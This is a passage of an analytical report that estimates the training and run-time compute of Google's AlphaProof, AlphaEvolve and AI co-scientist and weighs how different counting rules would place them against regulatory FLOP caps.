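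Pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to between 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP (TPU v4 at 10% utilization) and 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP (TPU v4 at 40%). To reach 10^24, TPU v4 chips would have needed about 46% utilization during reinforcement learning, the rate Google achieved in PaLM's much simpler pretraining. TPU v6e chips would have needed about 14%. The prover's total could therefore be above or below 10^24 FLOP depending on the chip, but it is very unlikely to be below 10^23 on either.

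For comparison, BFS-Prover, an openly released Lean prover, started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining it took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaProof used a similar amount of compute, but mostly for proving theorems rather than general pretraining.

### A published total that is too high

Kripner and Straka also give a single figure for all of AlphaProof's compute, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who took this for the prover's training compute would put it above 10^25, at least nine times too high by the estimates here. It is the product of 302,010 TPU-days and the peak speed of a TPU v6e:

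| Work | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| "Base training" | 10 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 |
| Further training on 244 test problems, at 500 each | 122,000 |

Kripner and Straka call their conversions rough, and made them to compare AlphaProof with NanoProof, not to produce a figure for a legal threshold. Their total assumes the faster chip and perfect utilization. It also includes the translator's work and the extra training AlphaProof did on individual problems when Google tested it. Reinforcement learning accounts for barely a quarter of the TPU-days.

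### Training on one problem at a time

AlphaProof is the only one of the four systems whose parameters can change while people use it. When a problem was too hard for a plain search, Google ran the training loop again on that problem alone. According to Google DeepMind, the system generated variations of the contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. The changes applied only to that problem, so AlphaProof in effect produced a separate copy of the prover for each hard problem.

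At 500 TPU-days per problem, with TPU v4 chips at 40% utilization, this took:

500 × 86,400 × 275 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about half a percent of the prover's earlier training, but it is a very large amount for one problem. The main reinforcement learning averaged 86 seconds on one chip for each of the 80 million statements in AlphaProof's training collection, while a hard test problem got half a million times as much.

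The systems took up to three days on the contest problems, and 500 TPU-days would have been enough to run about 167 chips for that long. Google may have used more for the contest than for its benchmark tests, since AlphaProof had only five problems to work on and much publicity was at stake. Ten times that 500 TPU-day budget would have added only about 5% to the total for each copy.

This could be counted as training compute, because the parameters change, or as run-time compute, because it happens only when someone asks for an answer. The distinction hardly matters if a cap applies to each copy of the model separately, because an extra half a percent would push a total past the cap only if it was already almost there. It matters a lot if all the copies count together, because giving all 244 test problems the full 500 TPU-days would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions, more than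 the prover's whole training before that point.

AlphaProof can also work without this step. *Formal Conjectures* reports a test of the improved version on 100 Lean statements, most of them either research results with known proofs or simple checks on definitions. The test used search alone and left the parameters fixed. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the statements with 1,000 rounds of search per statement and 48.7% with 16,000. Sixteen times as much search added less than six percentage points, which may be why Google turned to further training for the hardest problems.

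### What Gemini contributed

Google's fine-tuned Gemini model turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the *Nature* article. That is an average of about 80 statements per problem.

The translations did not all have to be right. If Gemini left out a condition, for instance, the result was a different problem, and perhaps a false statement. The prover could still learn from it, because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. Gemini supplied only the statements, so the prover had to find the proofs itself, and Lean checked them.

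Google DeepMind doesn't say which Gemini model it used. One second-hand report names Gemini 1.5 Pro. That fits the dates, since Google announced the model in February 2024 and the contest was in July. If the report is right, the translator's training took about 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Fine-tuning probably added very little, as it did for PaLM.

Kripner and Straka give a figure of 100,000 TPU-days for running the translator, a quarter more than for the main reinforcement learning. With TPU v4 chips, that comes to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization and 2.4 × 10^23 at 10%. By the same figure, each of the 80 million statements took an average of 108 seconds on one chip, which is a long time for a few lines of Lean. This may be because Gemini wrote out its reasoning first, or because Google threw away many of the translations.

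Gemini also generated candidate answers during the contest. Some olympiad problems ask for a value, such as the smallest integer with a certain property, and the prover needs a definite statement before it can start. For each such problem, Gemini generated on the order of a hundred candidates, which the prover tried to prove or disprove. A wrong candidate only wasted some computation, but if the right one was missing, the prover could not solve the problem.

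A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Its language model was also based on Gemini, but Google DeepMind says it trained this model from scratch on synthetic data. The model therefore seems to use Gemini's design but not its pretrained weights. AlphaProof solved three problems, which earned 21 of the 28 points in the medal-winning score.

Google has since connected Gemini and AlphaProof more closely. In AlphaProof Nexus, a later system, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly sketches a proof, gets feedback from Lean and passes some of the smaller goals to AlphaProof. In the test on 100 statements, *Formal Conjectures* reports 66% for a development version of Nexus, compared with 48.7% for AlphaProof alone and 22.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro answering in one attempt without tools. The systems had different run-time budgets, so the scores don't isolate Gemini's contribution. But Gemini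 helps find the proofs in Nexus, so it would be hard to argue that its training is irrelevant to that system. For the 2024 version of AlphaProof, there are reasonable arguments both for and against treating Gemini's training as relevant.

### Whether the translator's compute counts

The argument for leaving out Gemini's training compute is that the prover contains none of Gemini's parameters and was not trained on any proofs written by Gemini. Google trained Gemini for many uses and would have trained it without AlphaProof. Adding all of Gemini's training compute to every system that learns from its output would count the same computation many times. It would also be hard to know where to stop, since text written by language models is now common on the web and ends up in the training data of later models.

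Researchers often leave out the translator's compute. NanoProof trained on about 97,000 Lean statements from a public collection produced by machine translation. Kripner and Straka's total for NanoProof excludes the compute used to produce those statements, because nobody has disclosed it. That total is therefore not comparable with an AlphaProof total that includes the translator.

The argument for counting the translator's training compute is that AlphaProof, as Google built it, could not have existed without the translator, because the prover's training loop needs a large supply of statements and Gemini wrote nearly all of them. Also, if the compute behind training data never counted, a developer could use most of its compute to train one model, train a second on the first model's output, and report only the second model's small total.

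A middle position counts the computation Gemini used to write the statements, because that work was done for AlphaProof, but not the computation used to train Gemini. The European Commission's guidelines treat synthetic data roughly this way, while Aguirre's rule would also count Gemini's training.

The FLOP totals under each rule depend on the chip and its utilization. They are based on the assumptions that the prover's pretraining took 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP and that the translator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they exclude training on individual problems.

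| What counts | TPU v4, 10% | TPU v4, 40% | TPU v6e, 10% | TPU v6e, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover's training | 3.3 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus translating the problems | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus Gemini's training | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The choice of rule affects the totals more than uncertainty about the hardware does. In the last row, the hardware assumptions hardly matter because Gemini 1.5 Pro makes up at least 73% of every total. The uncertainty there is in the estimate for Gemini itself. If its true training compute is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of its error range, the totals in that row fall to between 4 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, all below 10^25.

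Counting Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute toward AlphaProof's would matter mainly if Gemini already existed when a compute cap took effect, because the prover could then be legal under one counting rule and illegal under another. If the cap had applied to every developer from the start and was low enough to forbid Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google could not have trained it under either rule and would have needed another translator.

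Nobody has published a test of AlphaProof with a weaker translator. A smaller model might have been good enough, because a bad translation wastes some search but can't cause the prover to learn a false proof. But the prover learns little from trivial or obviously false statements, and a weaker translator would presumably have produced more of them.

NanoProof's collection of statements was about 800 times smaller than AlphaProof's. Kripner and Straka estimate, again assuming peak speed, that NanoProof used 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP in total. It solved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of school-competition and undergraduate mathematics on which the best systems now score over 99%. Kripner and Straka say that it is not good enough for olympiad problems. Because its network, search budget and collection of statements were all smaller than AlphaProof's, we can't tell from this result how much of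 the gap a better translator would have closed.

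## AlphaEvolve and the Gemini 2.0 models

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs using two general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind trained no new base model for it, so a cap on training compute would have affected AlphaEvolve through the Gemini model that took more compute to train, almost certainly Pro. The evidence on Pro's training compute is poor. Epoch AI judges that it probably passed 10^25 FLOP but gives no number. The forum analyst who estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute suggests a figure 60 to 90 times that threshold, but is not sure that it applies to Pro.

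### The search loop

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system's mathematical results, compares the process to natural selection, with the language models supplying the mutations.

In each round, a Gemini model receives several earlier programs with their scores and generates edits to one of them. Users can arrange the evaluator's tests in order of difficulty, so that a bad program fails early and wastes little time. The edited program then goes into a database, which keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorers, because a search that only improves the current best can get stuck.

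According to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve white paper, Flash's speed lets the system try more ideas in a given time, while Pro's less frequent suggestions can advance the search a lot. The program that found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices came from 15 successive mutations.

All of this is run-time compute, and there is little of it compared with pretraining. The version of AlphaEvolve that Google now sells allows up to 100,000 programs in one experiment, and Google recommends keeping the background material in each prompt under 200,000 tokens. Suppose that the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, and that every prompt is 200,000 tokens long. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, reading the prompts takes:

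2 × 100 billion × 200,000 × 100,000 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.04% of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts, and the evaluators, which can also use a lot. Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to test a single program.

AlphaEvolve has also shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in that training, which made the operation 23% faster on average. This speeds up the operations without reducing their number, so it would not lower Gemini's total under a FLOP cap. Google DeepMind suggests training future base models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, but describes this only as a next step.

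### Why Epoch gives no number for Pro

Google has not disclosed Gemini 2.0 Pro's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The standard formula for training compute requires the model's size, so any estimate has to rely on hardware and benchmark scores.

Epoch AI decided against imputing compute from the scores because training methods had improved since the models for which it had done so. An imputed figure might still have been useful as a rough upper limit, but Epoch did not publish one. Epoch instead judged that Pro passed 10^25 FLOP based on a comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores and on Google's supply of chips.

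The comparison of scores is weaker evidence than it looks because the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time, which is also why Epoch didn't impute a figure. Google released an experimental version of 2.0 Pro in February 2025, a year after it announced 1.5 Pro. 1.5 Pro took an estimated 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold in a year, Google could have matched 1.5 Pro's scores with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. 2.0 Pro would therefore have to be clearly better than 1.5 Pro before its scores alone suggested more than 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for 1.5 Pro is also uncertain by a factor of several.

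Google's hardware is better evidence, although it shows only what Google could have done. By late 2024, 10^25 FLOP was a modest amount of compute for the company. A year earlier, Google could already have done that much computation in under three weeks, if the chip counts for Ultra are roughly right.

### The forum analyst's calculation

The forum analyst started from the fact that Google announced Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, the same day it made its sixth-generation chip, the TPU v6e or "Trillium", generally available to cloud customers. TechRadar, a technology news site, reported that Google had connected more than 100,000 of these chips in one network, and that customers could rent the hardware used to train Gemini 2.0.

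The analyst put the output of one such cluster at 3 × 10^26 FLOP without showing the sum. It's easy to reconstruct. Each chip has a peak speed of 918 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization for 95 days, about three months, 100,000 of them perform:

100,000 × 918 trillion × 0.4 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The analyst used three months and 40% for a similar estimate of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so those are probably the assumptions here too. Two clusters would then give 6 × 10^26 FLOP and three would give 9 × 10^26.

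Most of the uncertainty is in the number of clusters. The analyst inferred that Google probably had several because it had announced clusters this large, although customers could book only much smaller groups of chips. The analyst also took remarks by Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to mean that Google might have linked some clusters for pretraining. Neither point establishes that Google used two or three whole clusters for three months on one model, since it also needed chips for experiments, other models and answering users' questions.

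The dates are also awkward. A 95-day run that ended on 5 February 2025, the day of Pro's experimental release, would have begun in early November 2024, and realistically earlier, to leave time for post-training. The clusters would therefore have had to be complete and running well before Google offered the chips for general rental. This is possible, since Google can use its own chips before anyone else, but the number of chips it had in December is poor evidence of how many it had in October.

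The analyst also recalled a podcast in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called a tenfold increase in compute a good pace for each generation. Ten times the analyst's own estimate for Ultra is 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits the cluster calculation well. Multiplying Epoch's estimates by ten gives 5 × 10^26 based on Ultra and 1.6 × 10^26 based on 1.5 Pro. All three figures are above 10^26, but they depend on Google having followed a rule of thumb that Hassabis mentioned in general terms.

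Even if the calculation is right about the chips, the analyst thought it unclear whether the computation had gone into Gemini 2.0 Pro or into a larger "Gemini 2.0 Ultra" that Google had not mentioned.

### Which chips Google used

A more serious difficulty is that Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro as the first Gemini family trained on the TPU v5p, an older chip than Trillium. Google used several "pods" of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre, but the report doesn't give the number of pods or the length of any run.

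This is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's account. Google may have used Trillium for some of the models or some stages of training, and the v5p for the rest. Gemini 2.0 Pro is not among the four models in the report, so it could be an exception. But the other models in its family are better evidence of its hardware than a press article about a chip launch, and the estimated totals are much lower if it was trained on v5p chips.

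A v5p has a peak speed of 459 trillion FLOP/s, half that of a Trillium chip. The table gives the output of different fleets at 40% utilization.

| Fleet | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two v5p pods | 17,920 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 352 |
| Four v5p pods | 35,840 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 176 |
| Eight v5p pods | 71,680 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 88 |
| One Trillium cluster | 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 32 |
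| Two Trillium clusters | 200,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 16 |
| Three Trillium clusters | 300,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 11 |

Four v5p pods have about the same combined peak speed as the 14 SuperPods that SemiAnalysis attributed to the earlier Ultra model, and eight have about twice that speed. To reach the analyst's lower figure of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, Google would have needed about 42 v5p pods, or nearly 380,000 chips.

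The figures in the table assume uninterrupted training. Google reports that in one run, which it doesn't identify, its chips were computing for 93.4% of the time and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks, leaving about 89% of the elapsed time for useful steps. Similar losses would lower the table's totals by about a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty from not knowing the number of pods.

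### A range of nearly two orders of magnitude

Epoch's judgement and the forum analyst's calculation are consistent, because a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP has passed 10^25. Together, they leave a range from 10^25 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 90. On a logarithmic scale, 10^26 is near the middle of that range.

The v5p evidence makes the lower half of the range more plausible than the analyst's figures suggest. Two to eight pods running for 100 days would have performed roughly 3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. I would not rely on those numbers either, since "several pods" could mean twenty, and Google may have trained Pro on different chips. But they show that an ordinary-sounding run on Google's stated hardware could total more or less than 10^26 FLOP.

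Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so its records don't show whether the forum analyst is right. Epoch identifies Grok-3, released in the same month as Pro, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate. If the analyst were right, Pro would have used 1.3 to 2 times as much compute as Epoch's figure for Grok-3.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash

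There seems to be no published estimate of Flash's training compute. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* page lists a score of 135 on an index that combines more than 45 benchmarks, but no training compute. Estimating the compute from such scores would be especially unreliable for a small model that Google optimised for speed and price.

The standard formula at least gives the model size needed to cross each level. If Google trained Flash on 15 to 36 trillion tokens (the upper figure is the one reported for Alibaba's Qwen3), Flash would pass 10^24 FLOP with between 5 and 11 billion active parameters, and 10^25 with between 46 and 111 billion. A fast, cheap model most likely falls between those sizes, which would put its own training between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Epoch similarly considers OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o1-mini, likely to be below 10^25 because of their size.

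Distillation complicates the compute estimate. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the predictions of a larger "teacher". For each token, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the student learns to reproduce them. These probabilities give the student more information than the correct token alone would. Google says that it distilled the Flash-size models of the 1.5 and 2.5 series. It doesn't mention the 2.0 series in that passage, but it probably distilled the Flash-size models of that series too, since it would be odd to drop the method for one generation and then return to it.

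The teacher has to make a forward pass over the student's training text. If the student has N active parameters, the teacher has T, and the text has D tokens, the total is:

student's training + teacher's predictions ≈ 6ND + 2TD

If the teacher is five times the size of the student, its predictions take 10ND FLOP, more than the 6ND used to train the student. If a rule counted those predictions, a Flash model whose training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then total 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed a cap it would otherwise meet. Aguirre's rule would also count the compute used to train the teacher.

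If Flash learned from Pro or a larger model, a cap could also have affected Flash by preventing Google from training that teacher model. Google could still have trained Flash another way, but Flash would probably have been worse, since Google credits distillation with a significant improvement in its smaller models.

### Whether AlphaEvolve needed the larger model

Pro's uncertain compute would matter much less if AlphaEvolve worked nearly as well with Flash alone. Google DeepMind tested something close to this in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution. The search for faster matrix multiplication produced worse results when a single small model replaced the mixture of models. Google DeepMind describes the contribution of each part it removed, including the larger model, as significant, and says AlphaEvolve improves as the underlying language model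 does.

The small-model test is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited. Google DeepMind averaged three runs of each version on one type of problem and did not repeat the test on its other ablation task, a sphere-packing problem. It doesn't name the small model, which may or may not have been Gemini 2.0 Flash, or say whether that model alone ever found the 48-multiplication method. Removing the larger model also made the suggestions less varied, and variety was one of the reasons for using a mixture. Google DeepMind didn't test the larger model alone, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a stronger model from the benefit of using two.

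AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, also evolved programs to find new mathematical objects, but it used fairly small language models trained only on code, and larger models did not improve its results. It needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and it could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines. A developer under a strict cap could have kept building systems like FunSearch and made up for the weaker model with a longer search. This would not always have worked, because some of AlphaEvolve's programs take hours to test and nobody could test millions of them.

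Later work with other models points to a smaller role for Gemini 2.0 Pro. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and it reports good results for the cost with open-weight models. Its developers did not rerun AlphaEvolve, and they had newer models and knew which scores were attainable. Still, if such systems fell far short without Gemini 2.0 Pro, CodeEvolve would not have matched AlphaEvolve on more than half the problems.

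AlphaEvolve needs a language model that can write good programs, because its evaluators can only recognise them. The evaluators also need a lot of care, because the search will exploit anything they fail to measure. Some users think that the model gets too much of the credit. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) quotes one practitioner who attributes most of the results from systems like this to the design of the environment in which the model and the search work.

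### The models in the Google Cloud service

Google offered a preview of AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which announced the preview, still described a mixture of Flash and Pro. Google opened the service to all customers on 9 July 2026, and neither Gemini 2.0 model is now available in it.

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists six models: Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.5 Flash and a preview of 3.1 Pro. A customer can combine two of them and set how often the system uses each. Google's example sends nine requests in ten to 3.8 Flash and the rest to 3.1 Pro, much like the original arrangement. Customers who don't choose get a single model, which depends on the date:

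| Experiment created | Default model |
|---|---|
| Before 30 June 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 30 June to 28 September 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 29 September to 25 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| From 26 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon |

A Flash model working alone has therefore been the service's default so far, and some of the results Google advertises may have come from such a model. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs, and that the retailer Coolblue cut its forecasting error by over 5% in about 200 iterations. They don't name the Gemini versions used, so it is unclear whether either result came from a Flash model alone, and all the figures come from Google or its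 customers. A later Flash model may also be stronger than Gemini 2.0 Pro was, so success with one would not show that the original system didn't need Pro.

Little is known about the compute behind any of these models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a distilled mixture-of-experts model from the family that Google trained on v5p pods. Google says it increased the compute for reinforcement learning in that generation but does not say by how much, so an estimate based on pretraining alone would miss a growing part of the total. Google does not appear to have published parameter, token or chip counts for the six models now available, and Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops before their release.

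The general trend suggests some of these Gemini models are above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projects that around 30 notable models will pass that level by the start of 2027, and Google is one of the few companies with enough chips to train several. But the projection covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to identify which Gemini models are among the 30. AlphaEvolve also no longer has a single training-compute figure, because customers choose the model and two experiments on the same day can use base models with very different totals.

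## AI co-scientist: the same model family with more computation at run time

AI co-scientist consists of software and written instructions built around Gemini 2.0. Google describes no extra training for it, so its training compute is the same as its base model's. Google has not said which variant of Gemini 2.0 it used, and the total could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The system also does a lot of computation each time a scientist gives it a problem, which doesn't count as training.

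### How the agents work

A scientist writes a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Google's preprint describing the system, the software turns this goal into a plan, with settings such as whether to propose only new hypotheses. The supervisor agent then puts tasks in a queue and decides how much computation to spend on each.

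The generation agent searches the web for relevant research and drafts hypotheses. The reflection agent reviews them as a journal referee would, and the ranking agent compares them in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate. The evolution agent rewrites and combines the best ones, and the new versions go through review and ranking again. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses to remove duplicates and help choose which to compare. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in all the reviews and debates and writes a summary for the scientist.

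These agents all call Gemini 2.0 rather than separately trained models, and they differ in their prompts, the written instructions that Gemini receives with each task. The meta-review agent's feedback also goes into the prompts for later rounds. Google calls the system "self-improving" in the sense that its hypotheses get better during a run. Gemini's parameters stay the same, whereas AlphaProof's changed when it trained on a single hard problem.

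*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) rebuilt the co-scientist workflow using only prompts, one for each of six roles, and left out the proximity agent. The ranking prompt, for example, has a language model judge two hypotheses on novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. This shows that little of the design depends on training, though the copy may not work as well as Google's system.

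### The unnamed variant

The preprint identifies the base model only as "Gemini 2.0" when it describes the agents and the main experiments, although it is more specific about the rival models in its comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, while the range for Gemini 2.0 Pro is 10^25 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If AI co-scientist could have used either variant, its range covers a factor of 900, and a training compute cap of 10^25 FLOP might have ruled the system out or had no effect on it.

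The dates are weak evidence about which model produced the tested hypotheses. Google released the experimental version of Pro on 5 February 2025 and announced AI co-scientist, with laboratory results, on 19 February. Two weeks is very little time to generate hypotheses and test them on cells, so the hypotheses probably came from Flash or an unreleased version of Pro. An unreleased version is plausible because Google's medical team had used PaLM 2 two months before its launch.

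Google may also have used a smaller variant for the many routine comparisons and a stronger one for the difficult reviews. As with AlphaEvolve, whether a cap affected the system would then depend on the largest model.

### How Google measured the effect of run-time compute

The ranking agent scores hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and an unexpected result moves more points than an expected one. In the standard version, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

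chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning about 76%.

Google tracked these ratings across 203 research goals. The rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten both rose as the runs went on. However, the preprint plots the ratings against the share of each run's time that had passed and doesn't give the FLOP used. The results therefore support the claim that longer runs produced higher ratings, but we can't use them to estimate how many points a tenfold increase in computation would add.

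A more basic problem is that Gemini both generated and judged the hypotheses. The evolution agent revises a hypothesis after Gemini has criticised it, so later versions could win partly because they have features that Gemini tends to rate highly. Elo ratings are also relative, so a hypothesis can beat all its competitors and still be wrong.

Gottweis and Natarajan checked the Elo ratings against GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more likely to be correct. This is evidence that Gemini can judge quality to some extent, but judging an exam answer may be easier than judging an untested proposal.

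### What human experts thought

Seven experts wrote 15 research goals in their own fields, along with their best guesses at the solutions. AI co-scientist eventually surpassed both the other AI models and the experts' guesses in the automated ratings. Those ratings again came from Gemini, so a smaller test in which people compared the outputs is more valuable.

That test covered 11 of the goals. The experts preferred AI co-scientist's results to those of the other models and thought they had more potential for novelty and impact. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small. If experts chose at random between two equally good systems, a given system would still win on at least eight of the 11 goals about 11% of the time.

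Other evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Besides the leukaemia work, Google's collaborators tested the system's suggested treatments for liver fibrosis on small tissue cultures grown from human cells, and all of them showed promising activity. Researchers at Imperial College London asked the system how a family of mobile DNA elements had come to exist in many species of bacteria. It proposed that the elements use the tails of different bacterial viruses. The researchers had already found this in experiments but had not published it.

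These results suggest that some of the hypotheses were good. They are weaker evidence about the effect of run-time compute, because scientists guided the work and the experiments did not compare suggestions from short runs with those from long ones.

### What a run costs

The compute for one run is usually estimated at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* explains that the current commercial version can log the duration and the number of input and output tokens of each completed run for customers. The document does not give the number of active parameters or a typical token count, so an outsider has to guess both.

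TestingCatalog's *Google to enable research automation on Gemini Enterprise*, written before that version's release, described runs of about 40 minutes that produce roughly 100 ideas. Comparing every possible pair of 100 ideas would take 4,950 matches. Suppose that each match uses 20,000 tokens, enough for two hypotheses, their reviews and a debate, and that the model has 100 billion active parameters, the same guess as for AlphaEvolve. The tournament then takes:

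2 × 100 billion × 4,950 × 20,000 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

The number of matches is probably too high, since the system doesn't need to compare every pair, but the calculation leaves out the literature searches and detailed reviews. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, including checking their claims against papers and data. Even if a full run took 100 times as much computation as this tournament, that would be only 0.02% of 10^25 FLOP.

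A single result therefore takes much less compute than training the base model, and total run-time compute becomes significant only with heavy use. At 2 × 10^19 FLOP each, half a million runs would take 10^25 FLOP. Google has begun offering the system to individual researchers as well as companies, so this total will keep growing, while each model's training compute stays fixed.

### Why the training total leaves this out

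Running AI co-scientist doesn't change Gemini 2.0's parameters, so it doesn't add to the model's training compute. Leaving out run-time compute is also practical, because a developer can add up the training compute when a model is finished, but nobody knows then how much people will use it.

The training total understates the computation behind AI co-scientist's results because it leaves out the hundreds or thousands of calls to Gemini made for each set of hypotheses, including calls for ideas the system rejected. The run-time compute is the relevant figure for estimating how much computation one more result would take.

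If Google trained another model on AI co-scientist's hypotheses, the compute used in the run that generated them could count toward that model's training total under the European Commission's rule on synthetic data. Google has not said that it does this.

The example tournament, spread over 40 minutes, averages about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Around 12,000 such runs at once would reach Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running models, if the limit applied to their combined computation.

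Because caps on training compute don't count run-time compute, a developer could try to make up for a smaller base model by running the agents for longer. The 203-goal experiment can't show how well this would work, because it used Gemini 2.0 throughout. A weaker model would also be worse at comparing hypotheses, and if it often ranked the worse of two higher, additional rounds might do little good.

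### The version published in Nature

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed article on 19 May 2026, fifteen months after the preprint. Nature Asia's press release describes the system as "built with Gemini 2.0", the same generation as in the preprint, but doesn't name a variant. Google DeepMind's announcement mentions only "Gemini". These public descriptions therefore don't narrow the compute estimate.

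The AI co-scientist preprint calls the design "model-agnostic", meaning that a developer could replace Gemini with another language model, but its main experiments don't test this. The two announcements in 2026 report no such test either. The claim is plausible because the agents are defined by prompts, but the system may produce much worse hypotheses with another model.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in *Nature* the same week, is indirect evidence that this kind of work does not require Gemini. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and it helped identify potential treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's design differs from AI co-scientist's, so its success doesn't show that AI co-scientist would work equally well on those models. Both models are from about the same period as Gemini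 2.0, so Robin is little evidence of what a much smaller or older model could do.

### Moving to a newer Gemini

Google now calls the product Co-Scientist and has started using newer models in it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes an extended version that used Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses extra computation to reason before it answers. Schmidgall and a large Google team used this version to adapt recipes for growing semiconductor layers to a laboratory's equipment and other constraints. The laboratory then grew single layers of three materials, each on the first attempt.

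| Account | Date | Base model named |
|---|---|---|
| *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (preprint) | February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 |
| Nature Asia, on the *Nature* article | May 2026 | Gemini 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind's announcement | May 2026 | Gemini |
| Schmidgall | August 2026 | Gemini, with Gemini 3 Deep Think for some work |
| Google Cloud's product page | Current | Gemini |

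A different base model requires a new estimate of training compute, even if Google leaves the agents and their prompts unchanged. Google does not appear to have published a training compute figure for Gemini 3, and the range for Gemini 2.0 does not apply to that model.

The change also affects run-time compute. A model with more active parameters uses more FLOP per token, and a reasoning model generates more tokens for each task. But a better model might need fewer rounds to reach a good hypothesis, so the total compute for a run could go up or down.

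An estimate of Co-Scientist's training compute has to specify which result it covers, because the results came from different base models. The leukaemia, liver fibrosis and bacterial DNA results came from the system built on Gemini 2.0, while the semiconductor recipes depended on Gemini 3 Deep Think. A training-compute cap that allowed Gemini 2.0 but ruled out Gemini 3 Deep Think would still have permitted the first three results, but the semiconductor work would have needed another model.

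## The estimates set against the four cap levels

Every base model behind the four systems took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but at each of the three higher cap levels, the evidence does not establish whether at least one system is above or below the cap. In the table, a plain "above" or "below" means the cap lies outside the plausible range for that model. "Probably" means the range includes the cap but the evidence favours one side. AlphaProof has two rows because its prover and its translator used very different amounts of compute.

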